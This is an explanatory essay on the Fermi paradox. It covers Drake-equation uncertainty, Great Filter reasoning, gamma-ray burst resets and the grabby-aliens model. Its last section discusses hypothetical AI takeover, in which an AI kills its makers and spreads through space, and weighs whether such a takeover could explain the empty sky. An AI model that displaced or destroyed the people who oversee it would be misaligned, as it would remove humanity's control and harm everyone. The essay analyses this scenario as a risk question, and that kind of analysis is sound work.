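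### The Drake equation

People who expect company in the galaxy usually rely on the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961. It estimates $N$, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect now:

$$N = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

- $R_*$: how many stars form in the galaxy each year
- $f_p$: the share of those stars that have planets
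- $n_e$: how many habitable planets such a star has on average
- $f_l$: the share of habitable planets where life begins
- $f_i$: the share of living planets where intelligence evolves
- $f_c$: the share of intelligent species that become detectable
- $L$: how many years a species stays detectable on average

Astronomers know the first two factors of the Drake equation fairly well, but nobody has measured any of the last four. Most writers put in a best guess for each factor and multiply. Their published estimates of the number of civilisations in our galaxy range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them are above 100. If we knew that a galaxy like ours has 100 civilisations on average, the chance of finding it empty would be $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$.

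### Nine uncertain factors

Sandberg and colleagues use a made-up example to show the problem with multiplying best guesses. Suppose the chance that a civilisation arises around a star is the product of nine factors. All we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. By this estimate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations, and an empty one should be practically impossible.

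If a computer picks each of the nine factors at random from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this many times, the galaxy is empty in 21.45% of the runs.

The average is 100 in both calculations, so multiplying best guesses gets the average right. The mistake is to treat that average as the known true rate. Half of the random picks imply fewer than about nine civilisations, and only 18% imply more than 100, but those can go as high as 51,200, which pulls the average up. A few small factors are enough to bring the expected number below one, and we have no grounds for ruling that out.

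### From guesses to distributions

To apply this to the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues needed a range for each factor, and they began with published estimates. They repeatedly picked one estimate at random for each of the seven factors and multiplied the picks, so an optimist's figure for life might be combined with a pessimist's figure for intelligence. The average $N$ was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but 30% of the results were below one and 10% were below 10<sup>-10</sup>. They take a value below 10<sup>-10</sup> to mean that we are alone in the observable universe.

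These percentages are based on what researchers have written, and researchers may be overconfident, so Sandberg and colleagues also set their own ranges. For six of the factors, they gave equal weight to every order of magnitude between two limits. For example, $f_i$ runs from 0.001 to 1, $f_c$ from 0.01 to 1, and $L$ from 100 years to ten billion.

The remaining factor, $f_l$, does most of the work. They treat the origin of life as a chemical accident that happens at some rate $\lambda$ in each unit of volume, so that a planet with a volume $V$ of suitable material and a time $t$ to work with has a chance

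$$f_l = 1 - e^{-\lambda V t}$$

of producing life. The time is uncertain by about three orders of magnitude. The volume is uncertain by at least twenty, since the right chemistry might happen throughout an ocean or only in thin films near hot rock. The rate is far worse. If a protein of moderate size had to find its folded shape by trying arrangements at random, it would need more than 10<sup>200</sup> times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do, but the first living things had no evolution to help them. Sandberg and colleagues settle on a bell curve for the logarithm of $\lambda V t$, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They centre it on one origin of life per planet, which is generous, as it makes life almost universal in about half of all cases.

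With these ranges, the average number of civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million and the median is 0.32. There is a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, all before taking the silence into account.

The physicist Max Tegmark had reached a similar conclusion by a more abstract argument, which Sandberg and colleagues summarise. If we have no idea how far apart civilisations are, every order of magnitude for the distance is equally likely. Only six orders of magnitude lie between the radius of our galaxy and the radius of the observable universe, and there is no fixed limit to how many lie beyond that.

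### What the silence changes

Sandberg and colleagues then updated these ranges on four versions of the silence, from weak to strong.

| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median $f_l$ | Median $L$ (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| No civilisation around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 450,000 |
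| No civilisation using a whole galaxy's light, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10<sup>-19</sup> | 900,000 |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10<sup>-38</sup> | 1 million |

Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, use a different method and also conclude that the lack of signals is only weak evidence that we are alone. In their model, planets move at random between having no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which they broadcast in all directions. We can hear only planets within a limited distance, and only if their broadcasts reach us during the 65 years in which we have been able to listen. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance that we would have heard from anyone is below 42%, even if habitable planets are common. It is below 6% if other planets typically take about as long as the Earth did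 to reach this stage. However, the model doesn't include interstellar travel, so it doesn't explain why we see no colonies. A colony that had lasted a billion years would not need to coincide with our 65 years of listening.

In the last two columns, the median for $f_l$ falls by up to 37 orders of magnitude as the observations get stronger, while the median for $L$ falls by about half at most. This is because the silence rules out only combinations of factors that multiply to a large $N$. The remaining combinations need at least one small factor, and the factor most likely to be extremely small is $f_l$, because it is the most uncertain. Reducing $L$ from a million years to 100 lowers $N$ by four orders of magnitude, which is small compared with the uncertainty about $f_l$. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare, and very little evidence about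 whether we will soon go extinct.

This result partly reflects the model's assumptions. In the last row, the probability of finding the galaxy unsettled depends on how often civilisations arise and not on how long they last, so the estimate of $L$ could not have changed. That leaves $f_c$ to represent everything that might stop an intelligent species from spreading, and its range goes no lower than one in a hundred. This excludes a future filter that stops all but one civilisation in a billion. Sandberg and colleagues say the conclusion could change if $f_c$ turned out to be "radically uncertain", or if the uncertainty about past steps shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude.

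Allowing a wider range of probabilities for the future step doesn't help the pessimist's argument, though. Verendel and Häggström's second prior lets the chance of getting from our stage to a visible civilisation be as small as 10<sup>-100</sup>, as it does for the two biological steps. The expected value of that chance is 0.43% before accounting for the absence of visible civilisations and 0.42% afterwards, so the low estimate comes almost entirely from the prior.

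### How much rests on the origin of life?

The 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe depends entirely on the range for $f_l$. If the other six factors all take their lowest permitted values, their product is one in 100,000, so $N$ can fall to 10<sup>-10</sup> only if life begins on at most one habitable planet in 100,000. For anyone sure that life is more common than that, the 38% drops to zero.

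Is a spread of 50 orders of magnitude reasonable? The comparison with protein folding is a weak basis for it, because the first self-copying molecules may have formed with the help of catalysts that nobody has identified yet, and a random search would then be the wrong model. There is also something lopsided about the method. A fraction can't exceed one but has no lower limit, so each new source of uncertainty tends to make the universe emptier. Taken carelessly, this would mean that even discovering another possible route to life made life less likely. (A new route ought to raise the centre of the range as well as widen it.)

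Still, the paradox depends on showing that $f_l$ is not tiny, which chemists can't do at present. Moving the centre of the range for $f_l$ up by ten orders of magnitude makes little difference. Even setting every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature still leaves a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

Life's early start on Earth is a more serious challenge. Kipping's ratio of 13 in favour of a quick origin would cut the 38% to about 5%. But this mostly shifts the improbability from the origin of life to a later step. Sandberg and colleagues kept $f_i$ between 0.001 and 1 for simplicity. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who included complex cells, sex and intelligence, found that those steps could be far less probable than that range allows.

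### Counting ourselves as evidence

Sandberg and colleagues don't treat our own existence as evidence that civilisations are common, though it would be very strong evidence under SIA, the rule that favours hypotheses with more observers like us. Applying SIA to their ranges raises the average share of habitable planets that produce intelligence only from 7% to 50%, because scenarios with many civilisations already dominated the average. But it nearly rules out scenarios in which intelligence is extremely rare. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe drops from 38% to less than one in ten million, and the paradox comes back. SIA also favours hypotheses in which the past steps were easy, so the silence must come from something after our stage, which is how Grace arrived at a filter ahead of us.

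*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) shows how far SIA reduces this kind of uncertainty. Combining SIA with the absence of visitors, as Finnveden did, narrows the range of plausible rates at which expanding civilisations appear to about three orders of magnitude, however wide the range was to begin with. If such civilisations expand at a speed $v$, the chance that at least one is visible on our past light cone is $1 - v^3/c^3$, where $c$ is the speed of light. That is 88% at half the speed of light and 49% at four-fifths. Olson finds such precision suspicious and calls the use of SIA the weakest link in the argument.

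Brewer and colleagues make the same complaint about Neal's rule, which usually agrees with SIA. Someone who gives equal weight to every order of magnitude for the probability that life begins at a suitable site, and then applies the rule, becomes 99.9% sure that life begins at more than one such site in a thousand. They could reach this conclusion without ever having seen the sky. Under the rule that Brewer and colleagues prefer, our existence counts only against universes in which observers would be unlikely to arise anywhere. In a large enough universe, this barely changes Sandberg and colleagues' ranges.

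*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026), a re-analysis from March, takes a position in between. It counts humanity as one observed civilisation and compares that observation to a coin that has already landed heads many times. Judging whether the coin is fair means asking how likely those heads were before the tosses, even though the result is now known. If a theory predicts an average of $n$ civilisations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-n}$, which is below 5% when $n$ is less than about 0.051. Baak and Snoek discard everything below that limit. This reduces the share of the distribution in which $n$ is less than one from 26% to 2.4%, but the corresponding share for our galaxy alone falls only from 48% to 32%.

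(They start from 26% instead of 38% almost certainly because of a mix-up over units. A standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms is only about 22 orders of magnitude, and using it reproduces their figure.)

This does not mean there is a 97.6% chance that another civilisation exists. If $n$ is exactly one, the chance of a second civilisation, given that we exist, is 42%. The limit also depends on counting only civilisations within the observable universe, whose edge has no bearing on where life can begin. If space continues far beyond that edge, a civilisation will exist somewhere even when $n$ is one in a billion, and its members will see only their own civilisation in their observable universe, as we do.

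### What remains of Bostrom's fear

The effect on Bostrom's argument can be put as a limit. Let $F$ be the hypothesis that a large filter lies ahead, and $S$ the silence. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(F \mid S) = P(F) \times \frac{P(S \mid F)}{P(S)} \le \frac{P(F)}{P(S)}$$

If we were alone, we would certainly observe the silence, so the probability of silence, $P(S)$, is at least the probability that we are alone. If that probability is 38%, the silence can multiply anyone's belief in a future filter by at most 2.6, so someone who gave it 5% beforehand should now give it at most 13%.

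| Basis for the estimate | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before looking | Most that the silence can multiply belief in a future filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges | 38% | 2.6 times |
| Published estimates, recombined | 10% | 10 times |
| Their own ranges, updated on life's early start | about 5% | about 20 times |
| Their own ranges under SIA | under 1 in 10 million | no useful limit |

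For readers who reject SIA and accept how little anyone knows about the origin of life, the silence is therefore a weak reason to expect disaster. This is compatible with Bostrom's essays of 2007 and 2008, since he thought the filter was probably behind us. It also strengthens his warning about Mars. Suppose life turned out to begin on nearly every habitable planet. Under Sandberg and colleagues' other ranges, the chance of an empty galaxy would then fall from 52% to about 10%, and an empty observable universe would be impossible. The silence would be as puzzling as Hart thought, unless biologists could show that some later step was far less likely than one in a thousand.

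None of this lowers the risks we can identify without looking at the sky, because a civilisation that is alone can still destroy itself. It also gives no reason to reduce Bostrom's figure of at least 25% for an existential disaster.

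## Whether the silence is a matter of timing

Civilisations could be numerous and the sky still silent if none has had time to reach us. Hart thought this would require too great a coincidence in timing. Two later models are attempts to explain the silence without that coincidence. In one, disasters held back the development of civilisations across the galaxy until recently. In the other, fast-moving civilisations already occupy much of the universe, and observers like us exist only where they have not yet arrived.

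### A galaxy that keeps starting again

In 1999 James Annis suggested that gamma-ray bursts had delayed intelligent life throughout the galaxy. These are extremely powerful explosions, and a single one in the Milky Way might devastate life on a large share of its planets. Ćirković and Vukotić (2008), in *Astrobiological Phase Transition*, turned the suggestion into a model. Bursts become rarer as the galaxy ages, and the model gives their rate as

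$$\nu(t) = \nu_0\, e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad \tau = 5 \text{ billion years}$$

The rate therefore halves about every 3.5 billion years. Ten billion years after the galaxy's disc formed, it has fallen to 14% of its original value.

Ćirković and Vukotić simulated a billion stars. They gave each planet a random time to produce intelligence, between 100 million and 100 billion years, with equal weight for every order of magnitude. Each burst had a probability $Q$ of making a planet start again. When $Q$ is small, planets develop independently and many produce intelligence long before the Earth did. When $Q$ is large, hardly any planet gets several billion uninterrupted years, so those that produce intelligence rarely do so much earlier than the Earth did.

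The result is a history in three periods. At first the galaxy was lifeless. For most of the time since, it has contained pockets of simple life, and disasters have cut short almost anything more complex. Once the gaps between disasters are long enough, intelligent species appear in many places at about the same time, and they fill the galaxy within roughly 100 million years. Ćirković and Vukotić call this change a phase transition and think we are living through it.

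A transition lasting 100 million years takes up only 1% of the galaxy's history, so it may seem suspicious that we find ourselves in it. The proposed explanation is an observation selection effect. Nobody existed to look at the sky before the transition, and the sky will no longer be silent after it, so anyone who observes a silent sky must be living during the transition.

This explains why the question arises now better than it explains why we find ourselves in a small, early civilisation. If the galaxy is about to fill with huge civilisations, nearly all observers will live in those, which makes our position odd. The physicist Ken Olum had raised this puzzle for any universe in which large civilisations are possible. Ćirković and Vukotić admit that they don't know how much their model helps with it.

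### Why the silence would tell us little about our future

If they are right about the transition, no civilisation has had time to spread, whether civilisations at our stage nearly always fail or nearly always succeed. Both hypotheses therefore predict a silent sky, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the silence gives us no reason to expect failure. The model still has a large past filter, but this filter has been weakening for billions of years.

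Finding life on Mars would also be much less worrying if Ćirković and Vukotić are right. They predict simple life almost everywhere, so Martian microbes would fit their explanation and wouldn't be evidence that the filter lies in our future.

In his chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Ćirković repeats the usual warning that if the Great Filter is not behind us, we must fear that it lies ahead. But he thinks humanity's prospects are "quite bright" if galaxy-wide resets explain the silence, because the resets are becoming rarer and the galaxy has only just become a place where intelligence can spread.

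A falling rate of gamma-ray bursts is good news only about natural disasters. It doesn't reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, and the 2008 simulation leaves out self-destruction. Ćirković and Vukotić argue that humanity should make settling space one of its top priorities, because a species confined to the Earth has practically no chance of lasting as long as it takes to colonise the galaxy.

In the chapter, Ćirković also reasons in the opposite direction, from risk to the silence. He proposes a joint "risk function" that would combine a planet's local hazards, such as impacts and eruptions, with hazards that strike many planets at once. Together with the rate at which planets form, this function should predict how many civilisations there are and where to look for them. Local hazards may vary a lot between planets. Tau Ceti, a nearby Sun-like star about twice as old as the Sun, seems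 to have around ten times as much comet and asteroid material, so an Earth-like planet there has probably suffered many more impacts than ours.

He also considers an attack by extraterrestrials and thinks it unlikely. A war between stars would last centuries at least, and taking over an industrialised planetary system would require a large technological lead. He doubts that anyone has such a lead, because we see no signs of alien engineering. The phase-transition model partly supports him, because it predicts that any societies we find will be about as old as ours. But on an astronomical scale, such a society could still be a million years ahead of us.

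### How Ćirković ranks the alternatives

In his 2009 review, Ćirković sorted the proposed solutions by the assumption each one contradicts. The zoo hypothesis and the idea that we live in a simulation contradict the assumption that the universe is roughly as it looks. He calls such ideas a "council of despair", though he doesn't think they are all improbable.

The Rare Earth hypothesis gives up the assumption that our planet is typical. Its supporters hold that simple life is common but complex life needs an unlikely combination of conditions, including a large moon and a giant planet that deflects comets. Ćirković doubts that anyone can assess such conditions one at a time. Simulations by Jonathan Horner and Barrie Jones, for example, suggested that a planet like Jupiter often increases the number of impacts on planets closer to the star.

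Explanations that rely on catastrophes give up only the assumption that change is gradual, which Ćirković considers the easiest to give up because geologists had already abandoned it. He also prefers explanations with a few causes that act over a wide area. One gamma-ray burst can affect much of a galaxy, whereas nuclear war would have to break out separately on every inhabited planet. This preference uses Hart's point about the single exception as a rule for choosing between theories.

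One explanation in the review would be a future filter without any disaster. Intelligence may be an adaptive trait like any other, which species lose when their environment changes enough. Ćirković objects that evolution need not always work this way, and that the vanished civilisations should have left some of their engineering behind. He found no solution that met all his requirements. In the 2008 chapter, he suggests that a patchwork of several solutions may be the best we can do.

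### Are the bursts deadly enough, and frequent enough?

Astronomers disagree about how far from a burst life would be in danger. Ćirković and Vukotić cite four studies that found large lethal zones and a more recent one that found much smaller ones. The dispute has continued since. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* recounts that a group led by Tsvi Piran concluded in 2014 that the universe was inhospitable to intelligent life until about five billion years ago, while David Sloan and colleagues argued in 2017 that life could carry on underground or in an ocean.

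Ćirković and Vukotić reply that bursts are only a stand-in for any disaster on a galactic scale. This makes the model harder to refute but also less well supported, because the falling rate in their equation comes from observations of bursts.

A more serious problem is the precision that the paradox demands. If colonising the galaxy takes at most 100 million years, nobody can have had a longer head start than that. But the burst rate falls by only 2% in 100 million years, so conditions were almost as favourable then as they are now. A recent reset of every planet would synchronise them better, provided they all took about the same time to recover. In the simulation they don't. Some researchers blame a burst for the mass extinction at the end of the Ordovician period, about 445 million years ago. If it had reset every planet in the model, 18% of them would have produced intelligence more than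 100 million years ago, which is plenty of time to get here. (On Earth, that extinction didn't send life back to the beginning, either.)

Ćirković and Vukotić concede that their simulation only counts planets, whereas the paradox also depends on where civilisations are and how far they have spread. *Astrobiological Complexity with Probabilistic Cellular Automata* (2012) addresses the spatial problem with a model made of cells, and requires any acceptable history of the galaxy to be consistent with the silence. This is a reasonable way to narrow down a model, but the silence can't then count as further evidence for the histories it was used to select.

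### Grabby aliens

Civilisations could become more common over time even in a galaxy without disasters, because the chance of completing $n$ hard steps by time $t$ grows as $t^n$. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that this has a similar effect to a fall in the number of explosions.

Timing alone doesn't explain the silence. If the number of civilisations that have appeared grows as the sixth power of time, 64% of those that had appeared by now would be over a billion years older than ours. The explanation Hanson and colleagues give doesn't require civilisations to be the same age. They suppose that expanding civilisations are very far apart, and that once one reaches a place, nobody like us will appear there and see an empty sky.

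They call these civilisations "grabby". A grabby civilisation expands at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and disappears only if another displaces it. All other civilisations count as quiet. The chance that a grabby civilisation has begun in a given small volume by time $t$ is

$$\left(\frac{t}{k}\right)^n$$

unless another has already taken the space. Together with the speed of expansion $s$, this gives the model three parameters.

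The estimate of the power $n$ uses Carter's method of counting hard steps on Earth. With a window of 5.4 billion years, the 1.1 billion years remaining for complex life suggest 3.9 steps, while the 0.4 billion years before life appeared suggest 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate and consider anything from three to twelve plausible.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness" fits the timescale $k$ by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. This requires only that we have some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, not that we will. The paper compares the method to landing on a strange planet and estimating its gravity from how high you could jump, an estimate that is just as good if you never jump.

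We infer the speed $s$ from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations. They must either be absent or expand so fast that we would rarely see them before they reached us.

### Why our date counts as evidence

Humanity seems to have arrived very early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If intelligence requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is a million times as likely to produce it as one that stays habitable for five billion. Most civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1% of civilisations would normally appear as early as we have.

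If grabby civilisations fill the universe within the next few billion years, they will set a deadline after which no new civilisations can arise. Our date would then be ordinary among all the civilisations that ever exist. Our early arrival is therefore evidence for such a deadline, but only if we reason as though we are a typical civilisation.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues started from much the same oddity and inferred that planets around red dwarfs are bad places for life. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation works only if it rules out small stars almost completely, because we would still look early even if life were much more likely around larger ones. They also think most arguments against small stars assume that intelligence must evolve roughly as it did here. For example, flares and the loss of plate tectonics may matter little on a planet covered by ocean.

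### Why we would rarely see them coming

If a civilisation began to expand a billion years ago, its light has now reached everyone within a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of the universe. If its ships travel at half the speed of light, they have reached everyone within half a billion light years. Only observers between those two distances can see the civilisation but have not yet been reached by its ships.

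The shell that the light has reached but the ships have not gets thinner as the ships' speed $s$ increases. The ships have reached a fraction $(s/c)^3$ of the volume the light has reached, where $c$ is the speed of light, and this fraction is the same however long ago the expansion began.

| Speed of expansion | Warning time at a distance of 1 billion light years | Share of the region reached by light that the ships have also reached |
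|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 9 billion years | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 billion years | 12.5% |
| 75% | 330 million years | 42% |
| 90% | 110 million years | 73% |
| 99% | 10 million years | 97% |

If a civilisation expanding at 99% of light speed had begun anywhere in our past light cone, it would almost certainly have reached us already, and we would not be here. Observers like us should therefore expect to see nothing, even in a universe full of such civilisations. If they expanded at a tenth of light speed, almost everyone in our position would see at least one, and it would usually look larger than the full Moon. Hanson and colleagues conclude that speeds below about a third of light speed fit the empty sky badly, and that the true speed is probably more than half of light speed.

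### Estimates, and what they imply about our odds

With these values, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, or the equivalent of 100 to 30,000 Milky Ways, because most galaxies are tiny and the Milky Way counts as about a thousand average ones.

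If a galaxy like the Milky Way has 100 billion stars, one grabby civilisation arises for every 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> stars. The whole filter is then about 13 to 15 orders of magnitude, well below Hanson's earlier estimate of 22, because the new model includes many expanding civilisations that we can't yet see.

The model doesn't determine how much of this filter lies ahead of us. Hanson and colleagues represent that by a ratio $R$, the number of quiet civilisations for each one that becomes grabby. If we are typical, our chance of becoming grabby is $1/R$. They calculate how large $R$ must be for us to expect even one quiet civilisation within range of our searches. The results below assume a power of six, quiet civilisations that last a million years, and grabby ones that expand at nearly the speed of light.

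| One quiet civilisation expected | $R$ must be more than | Our chance of becoming grabby is then below |
|---|---|---|
| Active somewhere on our past light cone | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| In our galaxy at any time so far | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Active in our galaxy now | 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

If grabby civilisations expand at half the speed of light, the thresholds fall by a factor of four to eight. They would still be far above roughly 2.5 (a 40% chance), the median answer for humanity's $R$ in a Twitter poll by one of the four authors.

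So the better our chance of expanding, the less likely SETI is to find anyone. Someone who gives humanity a 40% chance of expanding should expect the galaxy to contain nobody else. A signal from a neighbour would suggest that quiet civilisations outnumber grabby ones by millions to one, and that we will probably stay quiet too. Continued silence is compatible with excellent odds but doesn't establish them, because our galaxy would probably look equally empty whether $R$, the ratio of quiet to grabby civilisations, were 2 or 1,000.

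$1/R$ also doesn't measure a civilisation's chance of survival, because a quiet civilisation may be thriving at home and a grabby one could be a machine that has destroyed its makers.

### Cook's replication

*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, by Cook, tests how much of this depends on the rules for reasoning from our own existence. Cook varied eight quantities, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, and the share of civilisations that become grabby. The table gives the probability that we are alone in the observable universe, under three sets of starting beliefs about the number of hard steps.

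| Rule | Few hard steps | Middle | Many hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, only observers in civilisations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

SIA strongly supports the existence of grabby civilisations. In the best-fitting of a million simulated worlds, about 7,000 grabby civilisations arise in a volume the size of the observable universe, but only 2.5% of civilisations at our stage become grabby. Cook had assumed that this share was at least 1%, so it could not have come out much lower under SIA.

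Hanson and colleagues implicitly use SSA with the class in the second row, but Cook could not reproduce their conclusion under that rule. SSA does favour hypotheses that make our date typical, but our date could be typical without a deadline if long-lived planets are uninhabitable. In one test, Cook began with only a 0.3% chance that no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years. Taking our date into account raised that chance to 55%, and the probability that we are alone was still around 58%. Inferring the habitability of red dwarfs from our date resembles the reasoning of Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, but so does inferring the existence of grabby aliens from it.

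Cook also thinks Hanson and colleagues change reference class partway through. To estimate the number of hard steps, they compare us with observers on planets that last about as long as the Earth. To show that we are early, they compare us with civilisations on all planets. If they used the narrow class throughout, they could keep their six hard steps, but we wouldn't be especially early, because star formation will end and all life on such planets will appear within about 50 billion years. If they used the wide class and allowed long-lived planets, our position would favour about one hard step, and the puzzle would largely go away.

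This seems the strongest objection to using the date of our appearance as evidence. It is a much weaker objection to the explanation of why we don't see fast expanders, which depends only on geometry and the fact that we could not have arisen in territory they had already taken. Astronomers may eventually settle part of the dispute. If they found that planets around red dwarfs suit complex life, SSA would give much more support to a deadline.

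### What if expansion is hard to see?

The fitted speed also depends on the assumption that grabby civilisations are visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine industry might spread with only a faint signature. If so, our failure to see a frontier would be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding within our past light cone, and small artefacts in the solar system would be a better search target than whole galaxies.

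Hanson and colleagues allow that expanding civilizations might alter space too subtly for us to have noticed. In that case they can no longer rule out slow expansion, and they suggest that astronomers look for long circular arcs where altered regions meet unaltered ones. Their deadline still holds if we would notice living inside an altered region. If the expanders leave young planets alone and hide well enough, the deadline fails too, and the model becomes another version of the zoo hypothesis.

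## Whether an AI that spreads through space could explain the silence

People who fear a future filter often name artificial intelligence as a candidate, but whether AI could explain an empty sky depends on what it does after killing its makers. It could go on to fill thousands of galaxies. Its makers would still have suffered an existential catastrophe, but an astronomer a billion light years away would have trouble telling the result from a civilisation that had flourished, because in both cases something would be rebuilding the stars.

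In an expansive AI takeover, an AI displaces its makers and then spreads through space, using matter and energy on a visible scale. Such an AI can't be the Great Filter, because its activity would be visible and we see none.

### A catastrophe that gets through the filter

The last of Hanson's nine stages is a colonisation explosion, and any kind of colonist counts. An AI that wipes out its home planet and then takes over the galaxy has therefore passed all nine stages.

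In *Beware future filters* (2010), Hanson calculated that if even a tenth of the filter's orders of magnitude are still ahead, our chance of starting a wave of colonisation is below 1%. Grace pointed out the same year that this limit applies to every kind of wave, including one that no human would live to see.

Gregory Lewis explained the argument for beginners in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"). The post starts from Hanson's remark that the disaster ahead can't be an unfriendly super-AI, "because that should be visible".

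The argument is easier to check in the earlier notation, where $N \times p$ civilisations reach our stage and each has a chance $q$ of becoming visible. There are two ways to become visible. The civilisation can expand under its own control, or its AI can take over and expand instead:

$$N \times p \times (q_{\text{own}} + q_{\text{AI}}) \lesssim 1$$

If AI takeovers are likely, the silence becomes harder to explain, just as it does if peaceful colonisation is likely, because both raise the total chance that a civilisation or its AI spreads through space.

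In his 2008 essay, Bostrom listed superintelligence "with destructive goals" among the existential risks, immediately before asking which of them could be the filter. His test requires that nearly all advanced civilisations discover the technology and that the discovery nearly always leads to disaster. A superintelligence could meet both conditions and still fill space with machines, and Bostrom himself expected AI-controlled probes to do the colonising. The test therefore needs a third condition, that nothing spreads through space after the disaster. An AI with destructive goals is still an existential risk if it spreads, but it could be the filter only if it does not.

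Most other disasters don't have this problem. From far away, a planet whose inhabitants died of an engineered virus looks like one that was never inhabited. But a physics accident that spread at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light would fail to explain the silence for the same reason as the AI, because astronomers would see its effects on the surrounding stars.

The exclusion also covers disasters that happen after a civilisation has launched self-copying probes. Even if the civilisation dies out, the probes carry on, so its extinction cannot explain an empty sky. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) therefore treats any filter that comes after such probes as irrelevant to the Fermi paradox.

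Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Eternity in six hours*, argued in 2014 that either the filter is early or AI is hard to build. He reasoned that an AI could easily colonise the universe, whether or not it obeyed its makers, so the filter must stop civilisations before they can build one. If AI is easy to build, we may be about to build it, so the filter must be behind us. On this view, any evidence that AI is easy to build is also evidence that the filter lies in our past.

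Armstrong's choice leaves out the possibility that civilisations nearly always destroy themselves shortly before they could build such an AI. That would be a strange coincidence, because different species presumably invent things in different orders, and the fatal invention would have to come just before superintelligence in almost all of them.

### Does it follow that a takeover is unlikely?

Many civilisations must have reached our stage before us for the silence to support the comforting conclusion, which many people draw, that an expansive AI takeover is unlikely to happen to us. If a million did, and none ended in a takeover that we can see, the chance of such a takeover is probably below three in a million, but if we are the first, the silence sets no limit on that chance.

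Suppose, for illustration, that takeovers by AI that spreads through space are equally likely to be common or rare among civilisations at our stage. Suppose also that, independently, the number of civilisations that have reached our stage is equally likely to be one (ours) or a million. If ours is the only one, the sky is certain to be silent. If there have been a million and takeovers are common, silence is practically impossible. If there have been a million and takeovers are rare, we can assume a 0.1 probability of silence, because some of the million would probably have become visible in another way.

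| Civilisations at our stage | Expansive takeovers | Belief before | Chance of silence | Belief after | Belief after, under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Common | 0.25 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.00001 |
| One | Rare | 0.25 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.00001 |
| A million | Common | 0.25 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| A million | Rare | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.99998 |

Without SIA, the silence lowers belief in common takeovers only from 0.50 to 0.48, but it raises the probability that we are alone from 0.50 to 0.95. The silence is weak evidence about how common takeovers are because there may well be no other civilizations in which they could happen.

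The figure of 0.1 hardly matters, because belief in common takeovers would fall only to one in three even if silence were certain in the last row. The result depends much more on the starting belief in company. With the 38% chance of being alone that Sandberg and colleagues calculated, belief in common takeovers would fall to 0.46. Someone who began 90% sure that a million civilisations had come before us would end at 0.34, and someone 99% sure would end at 0.08.

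Expansive takeovers would also have to be extremely rare to fit the silence if many civilisations came before us. If one civilisation in a thousand ended in such a takeover, a million civilisations would have produced a thousand of them, and the silence would be as hard to explain as if the figure were one in ten. Someone torn between a 10% risk and a 0.1% risk would therefore learn almost nothing from the silence, since both figures conflict with it if there were many past civilisations and fit it if there were none.

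### People who assume that we have company

In November 2010 a forum post titled *What I would like the SIAI to publish* argued that unfriendly AI may not be the most dangerous risk. (The SIAI was the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of AI.) If life is not unique, according to the post, a single other technological civilisation in the observable universe might have left visible traces. We see none, and in particular no AI burning up the stars to make paperclips. The argument depends on the assumption that life is not unique, and the silence is itself evidence against that assumption.

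*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* is a more recent attempt that starts from the Copernican principle, the rule of thumb that humanity is nothing special. It argues that if AI could consume the Earth and keep growing, the same should have happened in countless other places, and we would see stars suddenly change or disappear. Humanity's energy use has already grown by seven orders of magnitude, and the post predicts that some unknown limit will stop this growth within another five to seven, before its effects are visible from another star. It concludes that the usual fears about AI are misplaced and that we should worry about the Great Filter instead.

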